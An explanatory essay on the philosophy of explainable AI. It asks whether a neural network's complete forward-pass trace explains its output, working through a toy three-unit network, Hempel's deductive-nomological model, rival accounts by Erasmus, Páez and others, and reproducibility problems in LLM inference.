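# Is a neural network's own computation an explanation of its output? The definition of explanation in explainable AI

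## What happens when a trained network produces an output?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests methods for explaining the behaviour of AI models. Many of these models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long sequence of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it, record every intermediate number, and check the record by hand, so it is not obvious what an explanation could add to the record, or why the record is not already an explanation. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have no agreed definition of explanation.

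### Units, weights and the forward pass

A neural network consists of layers of small processing units, often called neurons because the design is loosely inspired by the brain. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight and adds the products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of the connection between two units. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed when the network is in use. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs whose settings determine which output goes with which input.

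A unit then applies one more function to its weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into 0. The network needs this step because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without something like ReLU in between, a hundred layers could do no more than one. A single weighted sum with a threshold can only divide the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary, which is too crude to tell a wolf from a white dog in a photograph.

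Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and call it network A. The inputs are two numbers that describe a request of some kind. Between them and the output y sit three hidden units, so called because they belong neither to the input nor to the output. They compute

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- h3 = ReLU(−x2)

and the output is y = h1 + h2 − h3. The system approves a request when y is at least 2.

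The weights are the multipliers in these formulas. In h1, the input x1 has weight 1 and x2 has weight −1. In h2 and h3, x1 has weight 0, so it does not appear. In the output, the three hidden units have weights 1, 1 and −1, which brings the total to nine weights. They are whole numbers here to keep the sums short; training would more likely produce values such as 0.9731. Most networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each sum, and in network A every bias is 0.

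A forward pass is the sequence of arithmetic operations a network uses to turn one input into one output. For the input (3, 1), the operations are as follows.

| Step | Weighted sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 2 | ReLU(2) = 2 |
| h2 | 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 |
| h3 | 0 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = −1 | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| y | 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 3 | 3 |
| Decision | 3 is at least 2 | approved |

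The trace of a forward pass is its complete record, which consists of the input, the weights, every intermediate value and the output. Each input has its own trace. If a second request comes in with the values (1, −2), the nine weights stay the same but everything else changes. Now h1 is 3, h2 is 0, h3 is 2 and y is 1, so the system rejects the request. If the first request comes in again, the network produces exactly the same trace as it did the first time.

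### Where the weights come from

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the conditions for approval into the code, and anyone who wants to know the rule can look it up or ask. The developers of a neural network instead collect examples, choose a measure of error, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the error is small, so nobody writes the rule.

LeCun and colleagues describe the usual training procedure, gradient descent. The network receives an example and produces an output, which is usually wrong at first. An objective function measures the error, or how far the output is from the desired one. The procedure then calculates how much the error would rise or fall if each weight were increased by a tiny amount. The list of these rates is the gradient. The procedure then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

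To follow one such step on network A, suppose the network is still in training and the weight of x1 in h1 is 0.8 instead of 1. A training example pairs the input (3, 1) with the desired output 3. The forward pass gives h1 = 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 and y = 1.4 + 1 − 0 = 2.4, which is 0.6 too low. If we measure error as half the squared difference, the error is 0.18.

Training finds the rate for this weight by working backwards from the error. At this point, the error falls at a rate of 0.6 as y rises. The output y rises one for one with h1, and h1 rises three times as fast as the weight, because the weight multiplies x1, which is 3. The product of the three rates is −1.8, so raising the weight slightly lowers the error. Training raises the weight by a small fraction of 1.8. If the fraction is 0.05, the weight goes from 0.8 to 0.89. With the new weight, the same inputs give a y of 2.67 and an error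 of just over 0.05.

Backpropagation is this backward multiplication of rates carried out for all the weights, layer by layer from the output down. It applies the chain rule from calculus. In practice, the computer averages the gradients for a small batch of examples, adjusts the weights, and moves on to the next batch until the average error stops falling. The developers then test whether the network also gives sensible answers on examples that were not used in training.

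Language models learn in the same way, but nobody has to label their examples by hand. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The error is large when the actual next token had a low probability. Newer models are then trained further with reinforcement learning. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) divide this stage into three repeated steps. The model generates candidate answers. An assessment step scores them, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Training then adjusts the weights based on the scores. The developers specify what counts as a good answer, but still not how the model should arrive at it.

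No one decides what h1 should stand for. A deep network's intermediate quantities come from a general-purpose learning procedure, which LeCun and colleagues call the key aspect of deep learning. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. No design document or designer's intention settles what a given unit is for, so we can only examine the weights and what they do to an input.

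### The same arithmetic at full size

Each of network A's nine weights is used in one multiplication and one addition, if every running sum starts from zero. A forward pass therefore takes 18 operations, plus three applications of ReLU. For large models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) similarly estimates that a forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. The estimate leaves out the tables that turn tokens into numbers and minor steps such as the non-linear functions.

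Meta's Llama 3 family of language models includes one with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is dense, so it uses all of its weights on every token. At two operations per weight, it performs 140 billion operations for a single token. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would need about 4,400 years to finish them.

That calculation produces one token. A reply of a hundred tokens, which is a short paragraph, takes about a hundred forward passes, or about 440,000 years at the same pace. The largest model in the family has 405 billion weights and would take more than 25,000 years per token.

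These figures are, if anything, a little low. Kaplan and colleagues' full formula has a second term, which grows with the length of the text the model takes into account. For the 70-billion-weight model and a text of 1,024 tokens, this term adds about 1.3 billion operations, or one per cent. At 100,000 tokens, it would nearly double the total.

Most large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism that network A lacks, called attention, to draw more heavily on some parts of the text than on others. Attention also consists of multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions. The forward pass ends in a score for each token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3), and a separate step picks one token. If that step involves chance, a full record of the reply must also include the random draw. The trace of a Llama 3 reply is then the same kind of record as the table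 above, but far longer.

### What there is to explain

Philosophers of science call the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained the explanandum, and the sentences offered to account for it the explanans (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948, *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*). Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The explanandum is that the mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The explanans is that the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room, and that the mercury then warms up and expands much more than the glass.

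Hempel and Oppenheim hold that the explanandum is a sentence, not the event itself. This matters for neural networks because one forward pass can give rise to different explananda. One is that the system approved the request (3, 1). Another is that it approves requests of a certain kind and rejects the rest. A third is that the weight of x1 in h1 is 1. The forward pass does not explain this third fact, since the weights were set before it began, so explaining it requires a history of the training.

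XAI research is divided in a similar way. According to Sharkey and colleagues, one line of research began with the question of why a model made a particular decision, and a later one began with the question of how a model solves a general class of problems.

Most of the first line is post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. One widely used method, LIME, varies an input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. This gives a feature attribution, a score for each part of the input that is meant to express how much that part contributed to the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives the example of a model that reads the film review "The movie was very good" and predicts four stars. An attribution might credit three of the stars to "good"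 and one to "very". For network A and the input (3, 1), an attribution method would have to divide the credit for the output 3 between x1 and x2.

The other line of research is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithms and representations inside a trained network. Researchers divide the network into components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test them. An attribution method would score x1 and x2 for the input (3, 1), whereas these researchers would want to know what h1, h2 and h3 do together for every input.

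Both lines start from the widely supported premise that a network's outputs need explaining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the fact that "the inner workings of models remain poorly understood" among the technical obstacles to managing AI risks. Yet the developers of these models have every weight and can record any forward pass, so the understanding they lack must be something other than the arithmetic.

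Camburu briefly considers explaining a prediction by giving the full chain of functions that the network applied to the input, but rejects this because such an explanation would be of no use to a human. That is hard to dispute for a model whose computation for one token would take 4,400 years to follow. It is much less clear for network A, whose trace fits into a five-line table that a schoolchild could check. Does that trace explain why the system approved the request (3, 1)?

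## Why might the computation already be a complete explanation?

Someone who thinks that it does can argue as follows.

1. Every line of the trace is true. The input was (3, 1), the weight of x1 in h1 is 1, h1 came to 2, and so on.
2. The trace entails the output. With that input, those weights and the rules of arithmetic, y can only be 3, and 3 is enough for approval.
3. The trace omits nothing that the network used. No other fact about the request, the developers or the training data entered the calculation.
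4. A true account that entails the fact to be explained, and omits nothing that went into producing it, is a complete explanation, unless explanations need some further property.
5. Anyone who thinks they do must name that property. It cannot be that the account leaves people feeling enlightened, because the same table would then explain the approval to one reader and fail to explain it to the next.

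Until someone names such a property, the trace counts as a complete explanation of the approval.

For network A, the first three steps are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, and the fifth puts the burden of proof on the critic. Researchers who publish explanation methods claim that their results explain something that the arithmetic alone does not, so it is reasonable to ask them what the difference is, even though failing to name a property doesn't show that there isn't one.

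Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) concede much of this argument in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field. They write that "a perfectly complete explanation can always be given" of a neural network by disclosing all its calculations and weights. By completeness they mean accuracy in describing how a system operates, and they consider an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The trace does well by this measure because it includes the weights, from which anyone can work out the output for any other request. A record of the intermediate values alone would cover only the request (3, 1).

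Gilpin and colleagues do not think this solves the problem, because they also judge explanations by their interpretability, which they say depends on the user's cognition, knowledge and biases. The image classifier ResNet, one of their examples, performs about ten billion operations on a single picture, and nobody could take in a list of them. A follow-up paper, *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019), requires a proper explanation to be both understandable to humans and true to the model. It also says that the technical explanations then available to experts do not answer why-questions, yet its own table lists some of these methods as answering why a particular input leads to a particular output.

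*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", since it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. The only reason they give why a complex model cannot serve as its own explanation is that it is not easy to understand. Network A has nine weights and presumably counts as simple, so its formulas would be its best explanation. They do not say how many weights a network could have before this stopped being true.

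### The trace as a proof

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the trace of a network f on an input x the "straightforward explanation" of its output y. They point out that the trace is a formal proof of the equality f(x) = y. For network A, the equality is f(3, 1) = 3, and the table in the previous section is the proof. They count the trace as an explanation, though a trivial one that is typically not good because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

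A proof shows that something is true, but we need a theory of explanation to decide when it also shows why. The best-known theory under which the trace could count as an explanation is the deductive-nomological model (from the Greek *nomos*, law), which Hempel and Oppenheim set out in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, work on this model and the reaction to it have shaped the later debate "to an extraordinary degree".

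On the deductive-nomological model, an explanation is a deductive argument whose conclusion states the fact to be explained. The premises must be true, and they must include at least one general law without which the conclusion would not follow. For network A, the argument could look like this.

- Law: for any two numbers x1 and x2, the system computes y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), and it approves the request if y is at least 2.
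- Particular fact: in this request, x1 was 3 and x2 was 1.
- Conclusion: the system approved this request.

The intermediate values 2, 1 and 0 are the steps that lead from the premises to the conclusion. The trace also contains the output, which has to be left out of the premises because it is the fact to be explained. Every sentence entails itself, so if that fact could be a premise, any fact would explain itself. The remaining premises, the input and the weights, are enough to derive the output.

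Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), calls an explanation deductively complete if it logically implies the explanandum as stated. His example of an incomplete explanation is Freud's account of his own slip of the pen. One September, Freud noticed that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" on a sheet of notes. He had few patients, and one had announced that she would arrive on 20 October, so he attributed the slip to a wish that the day had already come. Even if we grant Freud a law that slips of the pen express wishes, it follows only that he would make some slip expressing this wish, not that he would write that particular date. The trace is deductively complete because it implies both the approval and the exact value of y.

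An explanation can be complete in Hempel's sense and still leave something out. Suppose someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time, and the rod gets longer. The heating, together with the law that copper expands when heated, implies that the rod got longer. Hempel sees no grounds for complaining that this explanation ignores the stretching, unless the question was how much longer the rod got. So the trace more than meets his standard, and a shorter deduction that ignored part of the trace might meet it too. This is compatible with the argument for the trace, whose conclusion is only that the trace is one complete explanation, possibly among several.

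Hempel also provides the best support for keeping feelings out of the definition. The philosopher Michael Scriven had said that a complete answer to a request for explanation relates its object to "the realm of understanding" in some comprehensible way. Hempel replied that such expressions belong to psychology or to the pragmatics of explanation (how people use explanations with one another), not to the vocabulary of logic. He compared his models to the logician's concept of mathematical proof, since a proof can be valid even if most people cannot follow it. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, likewise reads him as holding that whether an explanation is good is an objective matter, as it is for a proof, while whether someone understands it depends on that person's beliefs and abilities.

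Hempel wanted a precise concept of explanation for one kind of scientific question, and he set aside other uses of the word, such as explaining the rules of a contest or how to repair a radio. The question of why the system approved a request looks like the kind he had in mind, because it asks about a fact that a sentence can state. But another philosopher could propose an equally precise concept with stricter requirements, and the comparison with proof would not rule it out.

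### Four accounts and a mammogram classifier

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the fullest defence of the view that neural networks already have explanations. It applies four established accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science, not only Hempel's, to the same medical system. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built the system to judge the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. It is a ResNet-18, a network of 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 of the 58,894 mammograms they had from 39,272 women. In tests, it agreed with expert assessments in 77 per cent of cases when choosing among four categories of density, and in 87 per cent when choosing between dense and non-dense. In clinical use, the figures rose to 90 and 94 per cent.

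Erasmus and colleagues would give a deductive-nomological explanation of one classification by listing the network's architecture, all its weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the system outputs the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction, and the resulting explanation is effectively a trace of the network's computation.

Hempel's inductive-statistical model covers cases where the laws are only probable. For example, a mutated BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, which can help explain why a patient with the mutation has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use the model to explain something different, the system's high accuracy, and they cite the training procedure as the statistical law and the training images as the particular facts. In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez objects that Hempel designed the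 model for individual events and that nobody has said how details of a training procedure could amount to a statistical law. He also argues that saying a reliable system was likely to be right explains nothing about a particular output. Both objections seem correct. Of the four accounts, this one gives the least support for treating the trace as an explanation, because the trace records no probabilities of that kind and does not show how the network got its weights.

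In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, published in 1984, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. That structure consists of processes that carry a change through space and time, such as a moving sound wave, and interactions in which processes alter one another. For example, noise cancellation happens because two sound waves of opposite phase meet. According to Erasmus and colleagues, each layer's operations in the mammogram system are causal processes, and the signals between units are causal interactions.

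The new mechanists, a group of philosophers who work largely on biology, explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that regularly bring it about, with no gaps in between. In protein synthesis, the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and the activities include the binding of one to the other. In a neural network, the entities would be units and layers, and the activities would be receiving, computing and sending signals. One could also describe the circuits in the chip, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need. A mechanistic explanation may stop at whatever level the discipline treats as unproblematic, and nothing suggests that the classification of mammograms depends on details of the hardware.

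Páez rejects both causal accounts for networks. He considers talk of signals a mere analogy, because a weighted sum is mathematical and numbers do not causally affect one another. He accepts that the computer's electronics are a causal process, but he doubts that anyone could match the electronic events to the network's operations. He also cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of a program uses a different set of physical parts.

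Páez is right that the equation f(3, 1) = 3 causes nothing. But what needs explaining is an event, a particular system's approval of a particular request, and it happened because a machine carried out the computation. The doubt about matching the computation to the machine's physical states seems too strong. Engineers design chips so that certain voltages stand for certain digits, and a programmer can read out the value stored for any unit at any step. If tomorrow's run uses different transistors, its causal history will differ at the level of transistors but stay the same at the level of h1, h2 and h3.

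### Does size make a difference?

Network A's trace has five lines, and the trace of a single token from Llama 3 would take thousands of years to read. Erasmus and colleagues deny that this difference in length affects whether either trace is an explanation. Their indefeasibility thesis is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable.

The argument covers each account of explanation in turn. If we replace the single law in a deductive explanation with a hundred more detailed laws that together entail it, the conclusion still follows. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by saying that someone brought a magnet close and that magnetic fields attract iron and steel. Adding the initial distance, the friction of the surface and the laws of motion makes the explanation harder to follow, but it is still deductive.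 In a statistical explanation, further facts may raise or lower the probability of the outcome, but the inference remains of the same kind. In a mechanistic explanation, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

The thesis allows for bad explanations. If someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that a magician had hexed it, the addition makes the explanation worse. Erasmus and colleagues hold that the deduction still holds despite the irrelevant premise, though other philosophers think irrelevant detail can disqualify an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues add that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant like the hex, because the network uses its weights.

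The thesis that complexity never stops an explanation from being one is plausible, and it creates a difficulty for Lundberg and Lee. If it is true and network A's formulas explain its output, then the formulas of a network with 70 billion weights explain that network's output too. Anyone who accepts the small case and rejects the large one has to say where the line falls and why. But the thesis applies only to things that are already explanations. Each argument for it starts with something everybody accepts as an explanation and shows that a more complex version still has the features that made it one. None of them shows that the trace of network A was an explanation in the first place. Erasmus and colleagues rely on the four accounts to show that, so someone who rejects those accounts can accept the thesis and still deny that even the five-line table explains anything.

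Erasmus and colleagues could reach their conclusion more directly by adopting the ontic conception of explanation, which Carl Craver defends, but they decline to. On this conception, the explanation of an event is the set of things in the world that brought it about, rather than a text, and it exists whether or not anyone describes it. Craver writes that there is no question of such explanations being right or wrong: "They just are." Every existing network would then have an explanation automatically. Erasmus and colleagues agree with Craver that producing understanding is not what makes something an explanation, but they think defending the thesis this way comes "at the cost of relevance". People who call for explainable AI want to be told something, and learning that an explanation exists somewhere inside the machine does not help them. Erasmus and colleagues therefore defend a claim about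 explanatory texts, meaning accounts that researchers can actually give. The trace qualifies, since it is a text that anyone with the weights can print out.

### Explanation without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues think that the many experts who say neural networks lack explanations have confused explanation with understanding. Drawing on recent philosophy of science, they argue that understanding a phenomenon requires both an explanation of it and some further condition that does not depend on the explanation alone. Philosophers disagree about what that condition is. For Michael Strevens, it is the psychological state of grasping a correct explanation. Henk de Regt requires a theory that is intelligible to the scientists who use it, meaning they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

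On either view, understanding varies from person to person. The engineer who built the mammogram system may understand an explanation of its output that means nothing to a radiologist. Complexity can therefore prevent someone from understanding an explanation, but it is still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the supposed conflict between AI systems' accuracy and explainability is really a conflict between accuracy and understandability.

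They reserve the word "interpretation" for turning an explanation into another one that is easier to understand. The new explanation may be approximate or cover fewer cases. Their toy example is a network that outputs the absolute value of a number, so 5 and −5 both give 5. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler rule that the output equals the input. On this view, LIME and SHAP are methods of interpretation, because they turn the explanation a network already has into a more readable one that is local and approximate.

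Separating explanation from understanding accounts for why researchers who have all of a network's arithmetic still ask for explanations. But it is a weaker reply than Erasmus and colleagues suggest to critics who build understanding into the definition of explanation. They argue that if understanding requires an explanation, it does not follow that an explanation requires understanding. This is logically correct, but it shows only that the two claims are independent. A critic can accept both and hold that nothing counts as an explanation unless it can give somebody understanding. Erasmus and colleagues also say the separation helps sort out the terminology, which is a good reason to adopt it, but others can still define explanation differently.

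### Trivial or false?

Páez thinks the whole approach fails because the claim that opaque AI systems are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes that produced the output, whether or not anyone has described them. If an explanation is a true description of those causes, the claim is false, because nobody can be sure of providing one for a deep neural network.

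Erasmus and colleagues reject the ontic conception for much the same reason, so the charge of triviality does not apply to them. The dilemma therefore depends on whether Páez can show that true explanatory texts are unavailable. One of his points narrows their claim without refuting it. The four accounts explain individual facts or events, whereas many researchers want to explain a whole model, which is more like a law than an event. Hempel and Oppenheim themselves had no solution to the problem of explaining laws. This point affects explanations of why network A approves requests of a certain kind, but not of why it approves the request (3, 1).

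Páez also argues that we cannot make sense of the path from input to output in a network with non-linear functions. In a purely linear system, each input makes its own separate contribution, but in network A, raising x1 by 1 raises the output by 1 if the request is (3, 1) and does nothing if it is (1, 3). Páez infers that such a web of influences does not lend itself to explanation. However, we can derive each of these results from the formulas in a few lines of arithmetic. At most, the web is too complicated for a reader to grasp, and Páez would need a further argument to show that it also rules out an explanation.

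Páez's objection about laws is more serious. Hempel required laws to be general in form, which ruled out any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts. He called such statements "conveniently telescoped summaries" of data about particular instances. Páez thinks a description of a trained model is such a summary. It lists the value of every weight, such as 1 for one weight and −1 for another.

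A bare list of weights is not a law, but the law in the argument for network A gives the output for any two numbers and does not summarise observed cases. However, it mentions one particular system, and Hempel wanted laws to make no reference to particulars. We could try splitting it into a general premise, that any device which correctly performs this arithmetic with these weights outputs 3 for the input (3, 1), and a particular premise, that the system is such a device. But the general premise is then a mathematical truth, which adds nothing to what the other premises already imply, so the argument no longer contains a law of nature that it needs. To meet Hempel's requirements exactly, a defender of the trace would have to add a physical law, for instance that circuits of a certain design, at normal voltage and temperature, output the sum of their inputs.

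Páez has thus answered the challenge to name a property that the trace lacks and that does not depend on anyone's feelings. The trace by itself contains no law, and whether a text contains a law does not vary with its readers. Yet a sentence or two about circuits would supply one, and it is hard to believe that people who say nobody understands Llama 3 are asking for that. It is also unclear what counts as a law. In Hempel's version of the model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, laws are regularities that meet certain further conditions, and Páez notes that philosophers still do not agree on what a law of nature is. He adds that Hempel's models now count as "museum pieces" because of other well-known objections. Páez's objection therefore removes one source of support for treating the trace as an explanation, but leaves open what a better explanation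 would contain.

Páez's last objection is that an explanation must be true, and nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers. He argues that neural networks are not what statisticians call identifiable, which means that no amount of data would rule out all but one setting of their parameters. In network A, for example, every output stays the same if we swap h1 and h2 along with their weights, or if we double the weights that lead into h1 and halve the weight that leads out of it. Since infinitely many networks behave exactly like network A, Páez concludes that we cannot know which of them produced the output.

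The developers of a network have its weights on file, and so does anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama 3. Identifiability limits what people can infer from data, but these people do not have to infer the weights. Páez writes that the true description of the model exists but remains "forever inaccessible to human subjects", which is false for them. It is true for an outsider who can only submit requests and read the answers. For example, if a company keeps its weights secret, its customers cannot check a trace that the company gives them. Páez would give up the word "explanation" in this field and ask instead whether people understand a system well enough to use it successfully.

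### What does "exact" cover?

A person with the right file still has a false record if the computation it records differs slightly from the one that took place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that observations of neural networks are exactly precise and that experiments on them are perfectly reproducible. This is true of network A, which uses whole numbers, but making it true of a large language model takes some work.

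Random sampling is the easier problem because it only adds the random draw to the record. Computers usually generate random numbers with a fixed formula that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw, and the explanation can include the seed as one more premise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software for running language models that lets users set a seed for each request.

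Users can also switch the randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt can still produce different replies. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

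The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240. Such differences are tiny in a language model, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues a different text.

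Thinking Machines Lab found that the forward pass gives identical results whenever it processes identical batches, so replies do not vary because the chip adds numbers in a haphazard order. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The wording of one person's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new versions were slower. A separate test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, and LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent.

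The type of chip also affects the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared replies at temperature 0 across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With numbers stored in 32 bits, accuracy hardly varied. With the 16-bit format BF16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

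Cooper and colleagues also ran seven matrix multiplications, the operation that makes up most of a forward pass, on three types of Nvidia chip. With Nvidia's standard routines and 32-bit arithmetic, none of the seven gave identical results on all three. When two chips gave different results, at least 88 per cent of the output numbers differed, though never by more than about five millionths of the scale of the output. With routines that fix the order of the additions, each multiplication gave the same result on all three chips, to the last bit.

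The researchers also found a difference that rounding did not cause. The standard template for one of the Llama models inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs that started on different days had different inputs. As a result, the researchers at first saw replies diverge on up to 37.6 per cent more prompts than they should have. A record of only what the user typed would have left out part of the network's input.

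This raises the standard for what counts as a trace, but it does not make the argument for the trace unsound. A record of every rounded result, in the order the chip produced it, entails that the model wrote "New York City", whereas the weights, the prompt and textbook arithmetic do not. Someone who runs the model again a week later, on another chip or a busier server, may get a correct trace of a different computation. To explain a reply after the fact, one needs either a record from the time or software that fixes the order of the additions, together with the full prompt and any seed. With all of these, one can reproduce every operation that led to the reply.

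## If every operation is known, is anything left to understand?

Erasmus and colleagues allow that people may fail to understand a network even though its output has an explanation. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) go further and hold that experts already understand neural networks. They call the common claim that nobody knows how these systems work "mysterianism", after the view that the human mind is beyond human understanding. They say that applying this view to a machine people have built is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

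Their case rests on three things the builders know. The builders know the network's mechanism because they designed it, and they also know its purpose and the mathematical function it should approximate. For network A, these would be the formulas for its units, the job of approving requests, and the function behind the desired outputs in the training examples.

Guest and colleagues add that people who say we lack "understanding" of neural networks are not using the word as a technical term, and that the word helps to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. They respond to the observation that networks surprise their builders by saying that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways we cannot predict or control.

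A system can be unpredictable even when the rules it follows are known. Physicists know the equations of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) but cannot predict its swings for long. A network is easier to predict in one respect, since anyone who has the weights can run it to get its output. If something about networks is still unknown, it must be something other than what they will output.

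### From one unit to many

Alon Zakai, a software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation, replied to the preprint in a blog post, *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level* (2026). Zakai quotes a passage from the preprint that compares networks to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. For example, it can use a patient's age and blood pressure to estimate the probability of a stroke. Statisticians understand this method, and a single unit in a network does much the same thing. Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are hundreds or thousands of units, and whether understanding one isn't enough to understand many.

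Network A, with only three hidden units, approves the requests (2, −10) and (−10, 2), where y is 2, but rejects the request halfway between them, (−4, −4), where y is −4. No logistic regression on the same two inputs can do this, because if a single weighted sum with a threshold approves two requests, it also approves every request between them.

Guest and colleagues could answer that we also know how the units are connected. We do, and for network A this is enough to work out the pattern behind its decisions. The difference h2 − h3 always equals x2. The unit h1 gives the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, or 0 if it does not. Network A adds that amount to x2, so it outputs the larger of its two inputs. The system therefore approves a request if at least one of its two numbers is 2 or more.

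This followed from the weights, but a reader could have checked every line of the table for (3, 1) without noticing it. Knowing a set of statements does not mean knowing everything they imply. Zakai mentions Fermat's Last Theorem, which is easy to state but took centuries to prove, and statistical mechanics, which taught physicists a great deal about large collections of particles whose individual behaviour they already knew. A few lines of algebra were enough to find what followed from the weights of network A, but researchers have done the same for only a small part of what a large language model does.

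Guest and colleagues concede one gap in our knowledge, the data that a network has compressed and stored. They compare networks to databases, which store data but don't understand the world. Whether a library keeps its documents on paper or in a searchable digital system, the interesting part is what the documents contain.

The comparison works less well for networks, because a network does not store its data in the original form. Suppose a chess network has reduced millions of games to a rule that scores a position by counting pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This rule is a crude form of compression, since any two positions with the same pieces get the same score. It also determines how the network treats positions that were in none of the games. To know what the network has stored, we have to find the rule, and we cannot work it out from the games alone, because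 another network could have compressed them differently. So if we do not understand the stored data, as Guest and colleagues accept, there is also a procedure that we do not understand.

### Between the goal and the arithmetic

Zakai classifies that procedure using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that we can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is how the system represents information and uses those representations to solve the problem. The implementation level is the physical or technical detail of how the system is built.

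Zakai's example is a traditional chess engine, written by programmers. At the computational level, it takes a position and picks a good move. At the implementation level, it is a program in a language such as C++ that runs on a particular processor. Between these levels, the engine could work in many ways. It might look up positions in a memorised list, calculate several moves ahead and score the results, or do both.

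Suppose we have to play against this engine. Knowing that it is designed to win would not help us much, and neither would inspecting the computer it runs on. It would help to know that the engine calculates only three moves ahead, because we could then prepare a threat that takes four moves to carry out, which its search would miss. If we learned that it relies entirely on memorised positions, we could play odd moves until it reached a position it had not stored. Even if we had the complete source code, we would search it for facts like these.

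The complaint that "understanding" is not a technical term doesn't affect the example, which can be stated without that word. The number of moves the engine looks ahead is an objective fact, and a player who knows it has an advantage over one who has only read the code.

Such questions can be hard to settle for engines based on neural networks. Anyone can download the weights of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess engine. Erik Jenner, Stuart Russell and their co-authors concluded that its network had learned to look ahead, but *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes this. Both sides know the arithmetic and the aim of the game, but they disagree about how the network chooses a move.

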